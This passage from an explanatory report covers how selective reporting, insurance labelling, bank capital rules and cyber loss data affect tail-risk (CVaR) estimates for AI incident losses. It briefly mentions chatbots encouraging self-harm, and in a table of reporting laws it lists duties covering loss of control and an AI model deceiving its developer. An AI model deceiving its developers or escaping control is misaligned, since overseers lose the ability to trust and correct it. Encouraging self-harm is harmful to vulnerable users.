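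Perrier doesn't fit the model to any losses. A first attempt to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to AI incidents would need exact dollar losses for several hundred comparable cases, and the fit would use only the few dozen above the threshold.

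## What does selective reporting do to the estimate, and can it be corrected?

Even several hundred exact losses would cover only the incidents that somebody recorded. If an incident's chance of reaching a database depends on the size of its loss, the CVaR estimate is biased, and adding more incidents from the same source doesn't remove the bias.

The reporting probability, w(x), is the chance that an incident of severity x enters the dataset. It links the recorded severity distribution to the true one:

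recorded density at x = w(x) × true density at x / R.

The density describes how common losses near x are, and R is the share of all incidents that enter the dataset.

### Four patterns of missing incidents

The table works through four patterns for a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of $1 million.

| What the dataset contains | True α | Apparent α | True 90% CVaR ($ million) | Recorded 90% CVaR ($ million) |
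|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same share of incidents at every severity | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the worst 10% of incidents | 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 | 65 |
| 10% of $1 million losses, rising with the square root of severity to 100% at $100 million | 2 | 1.5 up to $100 million | 6.3 | 12 |
| Every loss up to $100 million and none above | 1.5 | None, as the tail stops | 14 | 11 |

If w is the same at every severity, it cancels out and the severity distribution is unbiased, but the estimated frequency is too low. If the company in the earlier example, with a 10% chance of an incident each year, had recorded only half of its incidents at every severity, its true yearly 99% CVaR would be $100 million instead of $65 million.

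If the dataset contains only the worst 10% of incidents, the worst 10% of the records are the worst 1% of all incidents. An analyst who calculates the 90% CVaR from this dataset therefore gets the 99% CVaR for all incidents. For a Pareto distribution, this result is too high by a factor of 10^(1/α), which is 4.6 when α is 1.5 and 8.1 when α is 1.1. The 0.9 expectile is too high by the same factor. The analyst could not detect the mistake from the records, because the top tenth of a Pareto distribution is another Pareto distribution with the same α and a larger minimum.

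If w is proportional to x^b, the apparent tail index is the true α minus b. When w rises with the square root of severity, a true α of 2 therefore looks like 1.5. A true α of 1.4 could look like 0.9, which would make a finite CVaR seem infinite. The distortion stops once w reaches 100%, because an incident's chance of being in the dataset can't rise any further. In the table this happens at $100 million, but fewer than one in a thousand recorded losses are that large, so an analyst with 1,000 records would probably miss the change. Extending the apparent tail to a 99.9% level would give a CVaR of about $300 million, when the true figure is $63 million.

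Confidential settlements have the opposite effect. In the last row, companies conceal every loss above $100 million. Only one incident in a thousand is that large, but concealing them lowers the 90% CVaR by about a fifth and the 99% CVaR from $65 million to $37 million. If w instead fell in inverse proportion to the square root of severity, a true α of 1.5 would be estimated as 2.

The records alone can't show which pattern applies. An apparent α of 1.5 could come from even reporting when the true α is 1.5, from press coverage that favours large losses when the true α is 2, or from private settlements when the true α is 1. Every correction therefore needs information or an assumption from outside the records.

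### Which AI incidents go missing

Public incident databases draw mainly on news and trade media (Richards, Benn and Zilka, *From Incidents to Insights*, 2025). Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to get into such a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it on. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. Because losses compound over the six stages, 53% of incidents get through if the chance of passing each stage is 90%, but only 1.6% do if it is 50%.

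Mengesha and colleagues expect the best coverage for sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims who speak up, such as a fatal autonomous vehicle crash. They expect the worst coverage for slow, diffuse harms, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The total harm from such a model could be very large. The reporting probability therefore depends on the kind of harm as well as its size, so no formula for w(x), which depends only on size, can capture it.

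One of their case studies suggests how low w can be for milder cases. They estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These are rough extrapolations from figures published by OpenAI, including its statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. After removing duplicates and general articles from their search of the OECD's monitor, the researchers found one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. All four involved suicide, self-harm or a murder-suicide, whereas most of the estimated conversations presumably led to no physical harm, which fits a reporting probability that rises steeply with severity.

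Other gaps have less to do with severity. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and warned that sensational topics such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported. They expected under-reporting of problems that developers find during testing, which companies have little reason to publish, and of AI use that employees or students hide. Harms that build up over months are also likely to be missing, because both databases they used define an incident as a single event.

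Companies rarely fill these gaps themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents (1.7%) in their filings. US rules require companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so a large enough company may not have to disclose a serious harm. Amazon, for example, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of 150 incidents. Limiting the list to incidents with matching filings lowered the share involving malicious use from 43% to 8% and raised the share involving safety problems and failures of AI systems from 13% to 30%.

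Many records also arrive late. Among the records for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and when it was recorded, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. The most recent year or two of any database is therefore incomplete. If the worst cases take longest to emerge, because they depend on investigations or lawsuits, recent incidents will look milder than they are.

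Some incidents instead appear more than once. The OECD's monitor groups articles published within four days of each other, so later coverage can create a second entry for the same event. Severe incidents tend to stay in the news longer, which would give them extra weight in the tail.

### AI losses under other names

Insurance records often don't show whether AI was involved in a loss, though they should be more reliable than news reports because insurers investigate claims before paying them. In a November 2026 report, the insurer Allianz said that AI would not be among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, although businesses ranked it as their second-biggest risk. Many AI losses are recorded under cyber insurance, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability, which covers claims against a company's managers, according to *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance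 Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026). *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (Gibson, 2026) adds crime insurance to the list. Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims separately.

For these records, w is the chance that an insurer labels a loss as AI-related. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes a large "grey area" in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. This could bias the tail in either direction, because insurers probably investigate large claims more thoroughly, which would raise w for those claims, but it may be impossible to establish whether the criminals behind a major cyberattack used AI. Even a few missing labels could matter a great deal, since Allianz says that a truck crash blamed on a driver-assistance system, or a shareholder lawsuit over exaggerated claims about AI, could each cost the insurance industry about $100 million.

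Some losses are only partly due to AI. Allianz handled a claim from a retailer that used AI for forecasting and warehouse operations. When the platform running the AI had an outage, distribution centres switched to paper, which led to wrong orders and delays. AI did not cause the outage, but Allianz's head of AI claims said that dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Counting the whole loss gives a higher severity than counting only the extra loss from relying on AI, and insurers have no agreed rule for which to use.

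### Why random deletion is not a test

Vei and colleagues tested whether missing data would change the rankings produced by AIH, their score for ordered ratings. They deleted 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of their 816 annotations at random and recalculated the scores each time. The kinds of harm with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. They concluded that policymakers could confidently set the same priorities even with incomplete data.

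Random deletion is the case where w is constant. AIH depends only on the average rank, which random deletion does not change in expectation, so the test measures only sampling noise. A dataset that had already lost most of its worst cases would be just as likely to pass. On average, random deletion removes the same share of annotations at every severity level, although Vei and colleagues say it disproportionately affects high-severity ones.

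Selective deletion can reverse a ranking. Suppose that half of the incidents rated 4 or 5 in the earlier example of two kinds of harm never reach the database. A loses one of its two such incidents, and B loses five of its ten. AIH falls from 0.148 to 0.140 for A and from 0.160 to 0.132 for B, so A now ranks above B even though the database is missing only 3% of the incidents.

### Modelling the missing losses

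Selective reporting is easiest to correct when a database includes every loss above a known threshold u and none below it. A truncated likelihood then fits the tail using the density of each loss given that it exceeds u, f(x)/P(X > u). For a Pareto tail, this is the Hill method with u as the cut-off, and the missing losses do not bias the estimate of α.

An analyst can't tell from incidents above a reporting threshold how many smaller ones are missing, so has to assume that the same curve continues below the threshold. If losses start at $1 million, α is 1.5 and the dataset contains only the worst 10% of incidents, the threshold is $4.6 million. Extending the curve down to $1 million gives the correct 90% CVaR of $14 million, but extending it to $100,000 gives $1.4 million. It is safer to report the average loss among incidents above $4.6 million, which is also $14 million and requires no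 assumption about smaller ones.

News-based databases don't have a sharp threshold. Patrick de Fontnouvelle and co-authors faced the same problem with publicly reported bank losses in *Capital and Risk* (2006). They assumed that the chance of a report rises smoothly with the size of the loss, and estimated this curve together with the tail. Their curve can be written as

w(x) = 1/[1 + (h/x)^(1/β)],

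where h is the loss that has a 50% chance of being reported and β sets how gradually the chance rises. If h is $100 million and β is 2, the chance is 9% for a loss of $1 million, 50% for $100 million and 91% for $10 billion.

The method can separate reporting from severity only because it assumes that losses follow a power law and that w levels off for the largest ones. The largest losses then determine α, and the shortage of smaller losses relative to the power law determines w. With the values above, w is fairly flat only beyond about $1 billion. Anthropic's copyright settlement is the only known AI loss that large, so AI data could not support the fit. The method also assumes that w never falls as losses grow, which excludes the possibility that confidential settlements hide some of the largest losses.

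If the reporting probabilities are known, weighting is easier. Each recorded incident counts 1/w times, where w is its probability of being recorded, so a loss with a 25% chance of being recorded counts as four incidents. Suppose that, in the list of twenty invented incidents, losses of $1 million and $2 million had a 25% chance of being recorded, losses of $5 million and $10 million had a 50% chance, and the two largest were certain to be recorded. The twenty records would then represent 68 incidents. The 90% CVaR would fall from $65 million to $24 million, and the 0.9 expectile from $34.6 million to $15.4 million, while the estimated total harm would rise from $170 million to $250 million.

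The result is sensitive to w for the largest losses. If the $100 million loss had only a 50% chance of being recorded, the CVaR would be $38 million instead of $24 million. Weighting also can't correct for incidents that had no chance of being recorded, since there are no records of them to weight.

An insurer could estimate w for its own claims by taking a random sample of cyber, liability and crime claims in each size band and checking how many involved AI. Comparing the result with the number already labelled as AI would give a reporting probability for each band. Allianz is developing a way to classify AI claims by cause across all types of insurance, which would make this much easier. The classification would not help with claims where AI's role cannot be proved.

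### Comparing databases

Two databases that miss different incidents can be used to estimate how many are missing from both. If one has n₁ incidents, the other has n₂, and m appear in both, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂/m.

The second database contains a share m/n₁ of the incidents in the first, and capture–recapture assumes that it contains the same share of all incidents. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate the number of cases of a disease.

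Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two databases works only if being in one doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many of their sources, which would break this assumption. Differences in newsworthiness can break it too, even if the databases search independently. Suppose there are 10,000 incidents, of which 2,000 are newsworthy. One database finds half of the newsworthy incidents, the other independently finds three-quarters, and neither finds any of the rest. They contain 1,000 and 1,500 incidents, with 750 in common, so the estimated total is 2,000 (1,000 × 1,500 / 750). Together they hold 1,750 distinct incidents, so they appear to have found most of the total when they have missed 8,250.

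Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. If the analyst recognised only half of the 750 shared incidents, the estimated total would double to 4,000. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged their databases, they instructed a language model to keep records apart when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule is sensible for building a list but would inflate a capture–recapture estimate.

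Correcting a CVaR for selective reporting would require comparing databases separately within each range of severity, and the top range has very few incidents. If one database has three incidents in that range, the estimated reporting probability for the other database can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Comparing news reports with insurance claims would be better than comparing two news-based databases, because news and insurance sources overlap less. Even then, both are likely to include a spectacular loss, and both will miss a loss that nobody connects with AI.

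### Lower bounds and trends

Mengesha and colleagues don't try to reconstruct the missing incidents. They treat the number of recorded harms as a lower bound and estimate the total from the best other evidence available. They sort that evidence into four tiers:

1. direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as vehicle crash filings
2. a combination of partial sources
3. a range from experts
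4. no estimate, if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree

They also estimate exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for harm, to distinguish more dangerous systems from more widely used ones. Each estimate X has an uncertainty factor u, which gives a 95% interval from X/u to X × u. A simulation draws values from these ranges, excluding any harm estimate below the recorded number, and calculates how often each trend appears.

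In the chatbot study, harm rose by a factor of about 1.7 between 2024 and 2025 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. With a u of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the simulation gave a 59% chance that use was rising while harm per use was falling, and a 10% chance that harm per use was rising. The remaining 32% was too close to call. Two other studies, of cyberattacks and deepfake scams, which are among the harms insurers most need to understand, ended without a classification.

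Comparing two years removes a reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both years. The two broad entries that dominate the AI Incident Database's count of harmful chatbot conversations are both from 2025, while the count for 2024 was 2. Mengesha and colleagues avoided this problem by basing the trend on OpenAI's figures, but no similar source exists for most kinds of harm.

Finding more mild incidents raises total harm but lowers CVaR, so a lower bound on total harm is not a lower bound on CVaR. The number of severe incidents is more useful because confirmed cases give a lower bound on it. If investigators have confirmed three separate losses above $100 million, at least three have occurred, however many others are missing from the data. Analysts would have to remove duplicates and unproven allegations before counting.

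### Trying a range of reporting probabilities

An analyst who can't estimate w can still show how much it could change the CVaR. Suppose no incident in the invented list was more than k times as likely to be recorded as any other. The lowest possible CVaR comes from giving the milder incidents k times as much weight as the severe ones, and the highest comes from the reverse.

| Largest ratio of reporting probabilities (k) | Lowest 90% CVaR ($ million) | Highest 90% CVaR ($ million) |
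|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 |
| 2 | 39 | 97 |
| 4 | 23 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 |

As with any plug-in estimate, the upper end of the range cannot exceed the largest recorded loss. A fitted tail can give a much wider range. If the apparent α is 1.5 and w could be proportional to anything from x^(−0.5) to x^(0.5), the true α is between 1 and 2, so the CVaR could be anywhere from twice the VaR to infinity, even with unlimited data.

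The chatbot study suggests that k could be far above 10 for a list that includes mild incidents. The plausible range for k is narrower if the list includes only incidents that databases are likely to cover fairly evenly, such as deaths in countries with good press coverage. CVaR would then describe only those incidents, but it would depend much less on guesses about reporting.

Outside totals can rule out some possibilities. Hinton cites an FBI figure that AI-related cybercrime cost Americans $893 million in 2025. If an analyst multiplies the estimated frequency of these crimes by their estimated average severity and gets much less than that, the estimates must be missing either many incidents or some very large ones.

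### What the new reporting laws change

Legal duties to report could raise w directly. The table summarises the main rules in the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, and deployers who identify an incident | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most, 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | August 2026 in the original Act; in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 or August 2028 |
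| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control | 72 hours | January 2027 |

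The EU's high-risk category includes systems used for decisions such as hiring and credit. A single death is enough to require a report, so regulators could eventually have the data a truncated likelihood needs, a fairly complete record of severe incidents above a known threshold. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that the definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious. For researchers and insurers outside government, w may therefore hardly change.

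California's duty applies to far fewer incidents. Its catastrophic-risk threshold (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage) is so high that most years may have no reports of catastrophes, and a handful of cases would be too few to estimate α. If developers complied fully, though, one year without such a report would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the rate for the covered developers is below about three catastrophes a year, and ten such years would lower that limit to 0.3. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, which may show how many incidents happened but not the size of each loss.

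New York's law will mostly cover the same developers as California's, so comparing the two sets of reports would reveal little about incidents missing from both. New York's shorter deadline should reduce delays, but companies will report some incidents before anyone knows how much harm they caused, so regulators would need to update the severities later.

Each new reporting duty also creates a break in the data. If a law doubled the share of severe incidents that entered a database, the number of recorded severe incidents would double even if AI became no more dangerous. An analyst should therefore estimate the tail separately for the periods before and after a duty begins, although this leaves even fewer severe incidents in each period.

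## What happened when banks and cyber insurers estimated tails from few losses?

From the mid-2000s, large banks estimated how much they could lose in a very bad year from fraud, lawsuits, botched transactions and computer failures, which bankers call operational risk. An AI insurer or regulator would need to make almost the same estimate for AI incidents. The banks had far better data than anyone has for AI incidents, but international regulators still abandoned the method. Cyber losses are more like AI losses, and researchers disagree about whether the average cyber loss is finite.

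### The Advanced Measurement Approach

Under the international Basel II rules, a bank could set its operational-risk capital with its own model if its supervisor approved. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* requires a standard comparable to a one-year 99.9% VaR, the total loss that a bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand.

The rules left the choice of statistical method to the banks. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, describe the most common one, which combines frequency and severity:

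1. Sort losses into cells by business line (eight of them) and type of event (seven, such as external fraud).
2. For each cell, estimate how many losses happen in a year and fit a severity distribution.
3. Simulate many years from these estimates and find the total across all cells that only one year in a thousand exceeds.

Banks had to use data on their own and other banks' losses, scenarios written by experts, and indicators of how good their controls were. Their own loss records had to cover at least five years, or three when a bank first adopted the approach.

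The rules also allowed banks to give more weight to scenarios and control indicators where heavy tails and few losses could make a 99.9% estimate based mainly on loss data unreliable. In the US, where regulators required large banks to use the approach, this flexibility mostly disappeared. According to *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015), US regulators feared that banks would bias their own judgements downwards, so they wanted models tied closely to recorded losses.

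### A thousand-year loss from ten years of records

Many banks had 10 to 15 years of data. A ten-year record has a 1% chance of containing a year whose losses reach the 99.9% VaR, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 years of records.

The model therefore has to extrapolate, and how far depends on the tail index α. Ames and colleagues note that a single large event usually dominates operational-risk capital. If so, and if large losses follow a power law, the one-in-1,000-year loss is about 100^(1/α) times the one-in-ten-year loss.

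| α | One-in-1,000-year loss ÷ one-in-ten-year loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 22 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 720 |

Bank losses seem to belong near the bottom of this table. Chen and Wang describe a 2004 study in which Moscadelli used Basel Committee data to estimate α for each of the eight business lines. The estimates were between 0.7 and 1.2. Six were below 1, although only two were significantly below it. CVaR would have been infinite for those six lines, so a CVaR rule would have been even harder to apply than the VaR rule.

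### How far the capital figures moved

The best evidence on the choice of distribution comes from *A Tale of Tails* (Dutta and Perry, 2006). Dutta and Perry fitted a range of severity distributions to each of seven banks' losses and simulated a million years from each fit. Each bank had recorded at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. They called a capital figure reasonable if it was below 3% of the bank's assets.

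Several distributions passed the usual statistical tests but still gave absurd estimates, sometimes more than 100% of a bank's assets. Extreme value theory did worst, giving a reasonable estimate for only two of the seven banks. For more than half of the seven, the fitted tail had an infinite mean at every threshold Dutta and Perry tried. Statistical tests couldn't identify the right threshold because they accepted almost every one.

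Dutta and Perry preferred a flexible four-parameter distribution called the g-and-h, which gave a median capital figure of 0.79% of assets and reasonable results for all seven banks. But their 3% limit, which they admit is arbitrary, was about eight times the median that banks were reporting from their own models. Choosing a distribution because its results look reasonable also assumes that people already know roughly how large the tail is.

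Even with the distribution settled, its parameters can be hard to pin down. Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to one US bank's losses in a single category. Very different pairs of parameters fitted almost equally well, and the capital they implied could be $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. (Two of the three authors worked for a consultancy, and the third took part under a consulting arrangement with State Street, a bank subject to these rules.)

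Peters and colleagues show how this happens with simulated banks. Each bank has about 1,000 losses a year, ten of which come from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. Its parameter σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of these losses.

| Bank | Mean yearly loss, σ = 2.5 (€ million) | Mean yearly loss, σ = 2.8 (€ million) | 99.9% VaR, σ = 2.5 (€ million) | 99.9% VaR, σ = 2.8 (€ million) |
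|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 | 21 | 260 | 772 |
| Medium | 136 | 181 | 1,841 | 5,457 |
| Large | 769 | 1,101 | 14,610 | 41,975 |

Raising σ from 2.5 to 2.8 increases the mean loss by 33% to 43% but roughly triples the VaR. Ten years of data would contain about 100 of the heavy-tailed losses. Even if the bank could identify them, a σ estimate of 2.5 would have a 95% interval of about 2.15 to 2.85, so the data could not rule out 2.8.

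One new loss can have a similar effect. Ames and colleagues say that a large event can "blow up" a model, but they give no figures. Dutta and Perry's formula for a power-law tail makes it easy to work out an example:

capital ≈ threshold × (1,000 × yearly number of losses above the threshold)^(1/α).

Suppose a bank has recorded 50 losses above $10 million in ten years, and the Hill method gives an α of 1.5. The formula then gives capital of $2.9 billion. If the bank later loses $1 billion in a single event, the estimated α falls to 1.34 and the capital rises to $5.7 billion. The new loss is surprising, because the original model predicts one that large only about once in 200 years, but it hardly proves that the bank has become twice as risky.

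### Why regulators switched to a formula

In March 2016, the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the approach. The main reasons, according to its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), were that the models were too complex and that banks' modelling practices varied too much for anyone to compare the results. The committee said this had eroded confidence in banks' capital ratios. PwC's *Operational risk* (2018) adds that in the financial crisis, operational-risk capital proved too low to cover some firms' losses.

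Banks objected, partly because of the cost. The European Banking Federation's *EBF Final Response to the BCBS Consultative Document* (2016) cites a survey of 54 banks in which 75% would have needed more capital, with a median increase of 33% and a mean increase of 61%. The federation also complained that the proposal counted losses above €100 million up to 19 times, and wanted regulators to cap or exclude the largest losses. A cap would have made capital more stable, but it would have done so by discarding the observations most informative about the tail.

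Other critics argued that the formula measured risk badly. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope, who worked for two large banks, calculated in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016) that under the formula, two banks of similar size could differ in capital by at most 50%, however different their mix of small and large losses. Under the old kind of model, they could differ by a factor of more than 30. Internal models also gave more stable results than the formula in the paper's simulations, but those models fitted lognormal distributions to losses simulated from lognormal distributions. A real bank doesn't know which distribution its losses come from, and Dutta and Perry's estimates depended heavily on which distribution they chose.

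Peters and colleagues wanted to keep internal models but standardise them. They found that under the proposed formula, a bank's capital could more than double from one year to the next by chance alone. They also warned that the formula gave banks a strong incentive to hide losses, split them up or move them to another risk category. AI developers could have a similar incentive if their premiums or legal obligations depended on the incidents they reported.

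The committee adopted a revised formula in December 2017. As the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* explains, it starts from a measure of the bank's income and takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. The result is B. The formula then adjusts B for past losses:

capital = B × ln[e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8],

where L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years and e is about 2.718. If L equals B, the capital is simply B.

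For a bank with €35 billion on the income measure, B is €5.37 billion. If its losses have averaged €358 million a year, L is also €5.37 billion. One extra loss of €1 billion would raise the ten-year average by €100 million and the capital by about 8%. The increase is small because the formula uses average losses instead of estimating a tail, and it omits the extra weight that the proposal gave to the largest losses.

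Countries may also ignore past losses altogether. Australia, the EU and the UK have chosen to do so, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore include them, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*. The UK's bank regulator gave three reasons, which apply at least as well to AI: data on large losses are scarce, one rare event is generally a poor guide to the next, and old losses become less informative as businesses change.

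Regulators stopped relying on these models to set minimum capital, but not all banks discarded them. ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) says many banks see a chance to adapt theirs for day-to-day risk management. A model can help a bank compare its own risks even if the model's 99.9% estimate is too unstable to set legally required capital.

### What the banks had that AI developers lack

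Operational losses pass through a bank's own accounts, so a bank can compile a fairly complete list of those above a fixed threshold, such as €10,000. But much of the harm from AI falls on users and third parties, and a developer may never hear about it. Banks also shared a set of loss categories, although people could disagree about which one applied. Ames and colleagues ask whether rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was internal fraud or an improper business practice. A large loss could have no noticeable effect on capital in one category and a huge effect in another.

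Banks also pooled their losses. The largest pool, the Operational Riskdata eXchange (ORX), had 65 member firms in 20 countries and about 350,000 losses when Ames and colleagues wrote in 2015. Members must report every loss above €20,000. Earlier databases relied on news reports, so their users had to model which losses were reported, as de Fontnouvelle and co-authors did. Analysts don't need such a model when a pool is nearly complete above a known threshold.

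A serious drawback of the pool was that ORX, to protect its members, removed everything about each loss except its region, business line and event type. Other banks' LIBOR penalties could raise the capital required of a bank that had nothing to do with setting LIBOR, and that bank had too little information to persuade a regulator to exclude them. An AI pool with the same rules might make a company that sells coding tools hold capital for lawsuits over companion chatbots. To avoid this, the pool would need to record at least which model was involved in each incident, what it was doing and which safeguards were in place.

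Ames and colleagues suggest two ways to make the models more stable, and both would suit AI better than the original approach. Under the first, regulators would set the shape of the tail for all banks, and each bank would estimate only the scale of its losses. In the earlier example, with α fixed at 1.5, the new $1 billion loss would raise capital by about 1% instead of nearly doubling it. Under the second, a bank would estimate a less extreme figure, such as a 95% VaR, and multiply it by a number that regulators choose.

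The multiplier depends on the same assumption about the tail. To get from a one-in-20-year loss to a one-in-1,000-year loss, you multiply by 50^(1/α), which is about 7 if α is 2 and 50 if α is 1. Neither method provides new evidence about the tail, but both make the assumption visible and the same for every company. For AI, a regulator could publish results for two or three values of α.

### Estimates of the cyber tail

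Most published tail indices for cyber losses come from public records rather than insurers' claims. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) studied how many people's personal data each breach exposed. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) did the same for breaches of more than 50,000 records and fitted a power law with an upper limit.

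Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, measured losses in money instead. They identified roughly 1,600 cyber losses in a database of publicly reported operational losses, and Chen and Wang's range of 0.6 to 0.7 is based partly on their study. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) uses monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 collected by Advisen, a data company. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) uses complaints that victims of cybercrime filed with the French gendarmerie.

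| Study | Unit | Estimated α | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | People affected | 0.7 ± 0.1 | Infinite |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Records exposed | 0.57 in 2007, falling to 0.37 in 2015 | Finite, because of the upper limit |
| Eling and Wirfs | Money | 0.6 to 0.7 | Infinite |
| *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* | Money | Below 1 in most sectors and risk categories | Infinite |
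| *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* | Money | Above 1 | Finite |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. A breach of 100 million records doesn't usually cost 100 times as much as a breach of one million, because expenses such as the investigation don't grow in proportion. If cost grows as the number of records to the power g, the tail index α for cost is the α for records divided by g. With an α of 0.7 for records and a g of 0.5, the α for cost is 1.4, so the mean is infinite in records but finite in dollars. The same could happen with AI incidents measured in conversations or users affected.

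Selective reporting probably also makes the tail look heavier in news-based data. If the chance of a news report rose with the square root of the loss, Eling and Wirfs's range of 0.6 to 0.7 would correspond to a true α of 1.1 to 1.2, and the mean would be finite. The French complaints probably have the opposite bias, since they include individuals and small firms with less to lose. None of this shows which estimate is right, but an infinite mean in news-based data is weak evidence of an infinite mean in all cyber losses.

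Wheatley and colleagues' model shows the risk of capping a tail. They estimated that the largest possible breach was about 200 million records, and expected this limit to grow by half over five years. In 2017, Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts, 15 times the estimated limit. The breach had happened during the period their data covered, but its size was not yet public. With an α of 0.37, raising the limit from 200 million to 3 billion increases the average size of breaches above 50,000 records from about 6 million to 31 million.

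The cyber estimates of α disagree so much that a prior for AI losses based on them should cover a wide range of values, not just those near 0.65.

### Pooled cyber claims

Insurers' claims data avoid some of these problems. An insurer knows how many policies it has sold, so it can calculate how often claims happen, and it checks a loss before paying. In 2021, seven large insurers set up CyberAcuView to pool their cyber data. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar database for AI incidents that would use standard categories and combine public reports with private data from policyholders.

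Pooling losses across insurers can make an estimate of α much more precise. If one insurer has 50 large losses and an estimated α of 1.5, the ratio of CVaR to VaR could be anywhere from about 2 to 13. If seven such insurers pool 350 losses, the range narrows to 2.5 to 3.9. This assumes that the losses are independent and come from the same distribution.

That assumption is doubtful for cyber losses and probably more doubtful for AI. The NotPetya malware hit many large companies at once in 2017, and pooling ten years of records from each of seven insurers still covers only ten years of such events. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of foundation models account for more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could produce claims at every insurer in the pool.

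Policy limits also distort claims data. If a policy pays at most $10 million, the insurer's records may show $10 million for any larger loss. Suppose losses start at $1 million and have a true α of 0.9, so the mean is infinite. About one claim in eight would reach the limit, and the Hill method applied to the payments would give an α of 1.03, which wrongly implies a finite mean. An analyst can correct for this by treating those payments as minimum losses, but only if the database records which claims reached the limit.

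No published cyber tail index appears to use CyberAcuView's data, so it is hard to tell how much the pool has improved tail estimates. The clearest benefit of pooled claims that Trout and colleagues describe is prevention. The Closed Claims Project developed best practices from the medical malpractice claims it collected, which helped reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to get. Developing those practices required detailed accounts of what went wrong, but not a reliable estimate of the worst possible loss.

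Cyber insurers could offer limited cover at first and expand it as their loss data improved. Trout and colleagues expect this approach to fail for frontier AI, because the systems change faster than insurers can model the losses.

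## Can scenarios, expert judgement and test runs replace missing losses?

An insurer that can't wait for AI losses to accumulate could use loss data from a better-measured risk, ask experts, estimate the losses from hypothetical disasters, or study how AI agents behave in tests. Each method can produce a CVaR estimate, but the estimate usually depends on at least one number that nobody has measured.

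### Lookalike distributions

A lookalike is a distribution borrowed from a similar process with better records. Perrier's paper on scenario modelling uses lookalikes in four steps:

1. Split a process into stages, and give each stage a distribution of costs or delays based on the version without AI.
2. Where AI takes over a stage, adjust the distribution, for example by lowering the average and adding a small chance ε of an extreme failure.
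3. Link the stages, so that trouble in one can spread to the next.
4. Simulate many runs and calculate the CVaR of the total.

The paper's example is an invented business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Manual picking takes 10 time units on average. Robots average 8 on 98% of picks, but the times for the other 2% come from a Pareto distribution.

Perrier links the stages with a copula and a Markov chain. The copula joins the separate distributions and sets how strongly they vary together. The Markov chain moves each stage between states such as "operational" and "major failure" with fixed probabilities.

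| | 95% VaR, copula | 95% CVaR, copula | 95% CVaR, Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42.8 | 50.5 | 129.8 |
| AI for picking only | 37.8 | 44.8 | 165.6 |
| AI for all three stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 210.8 |

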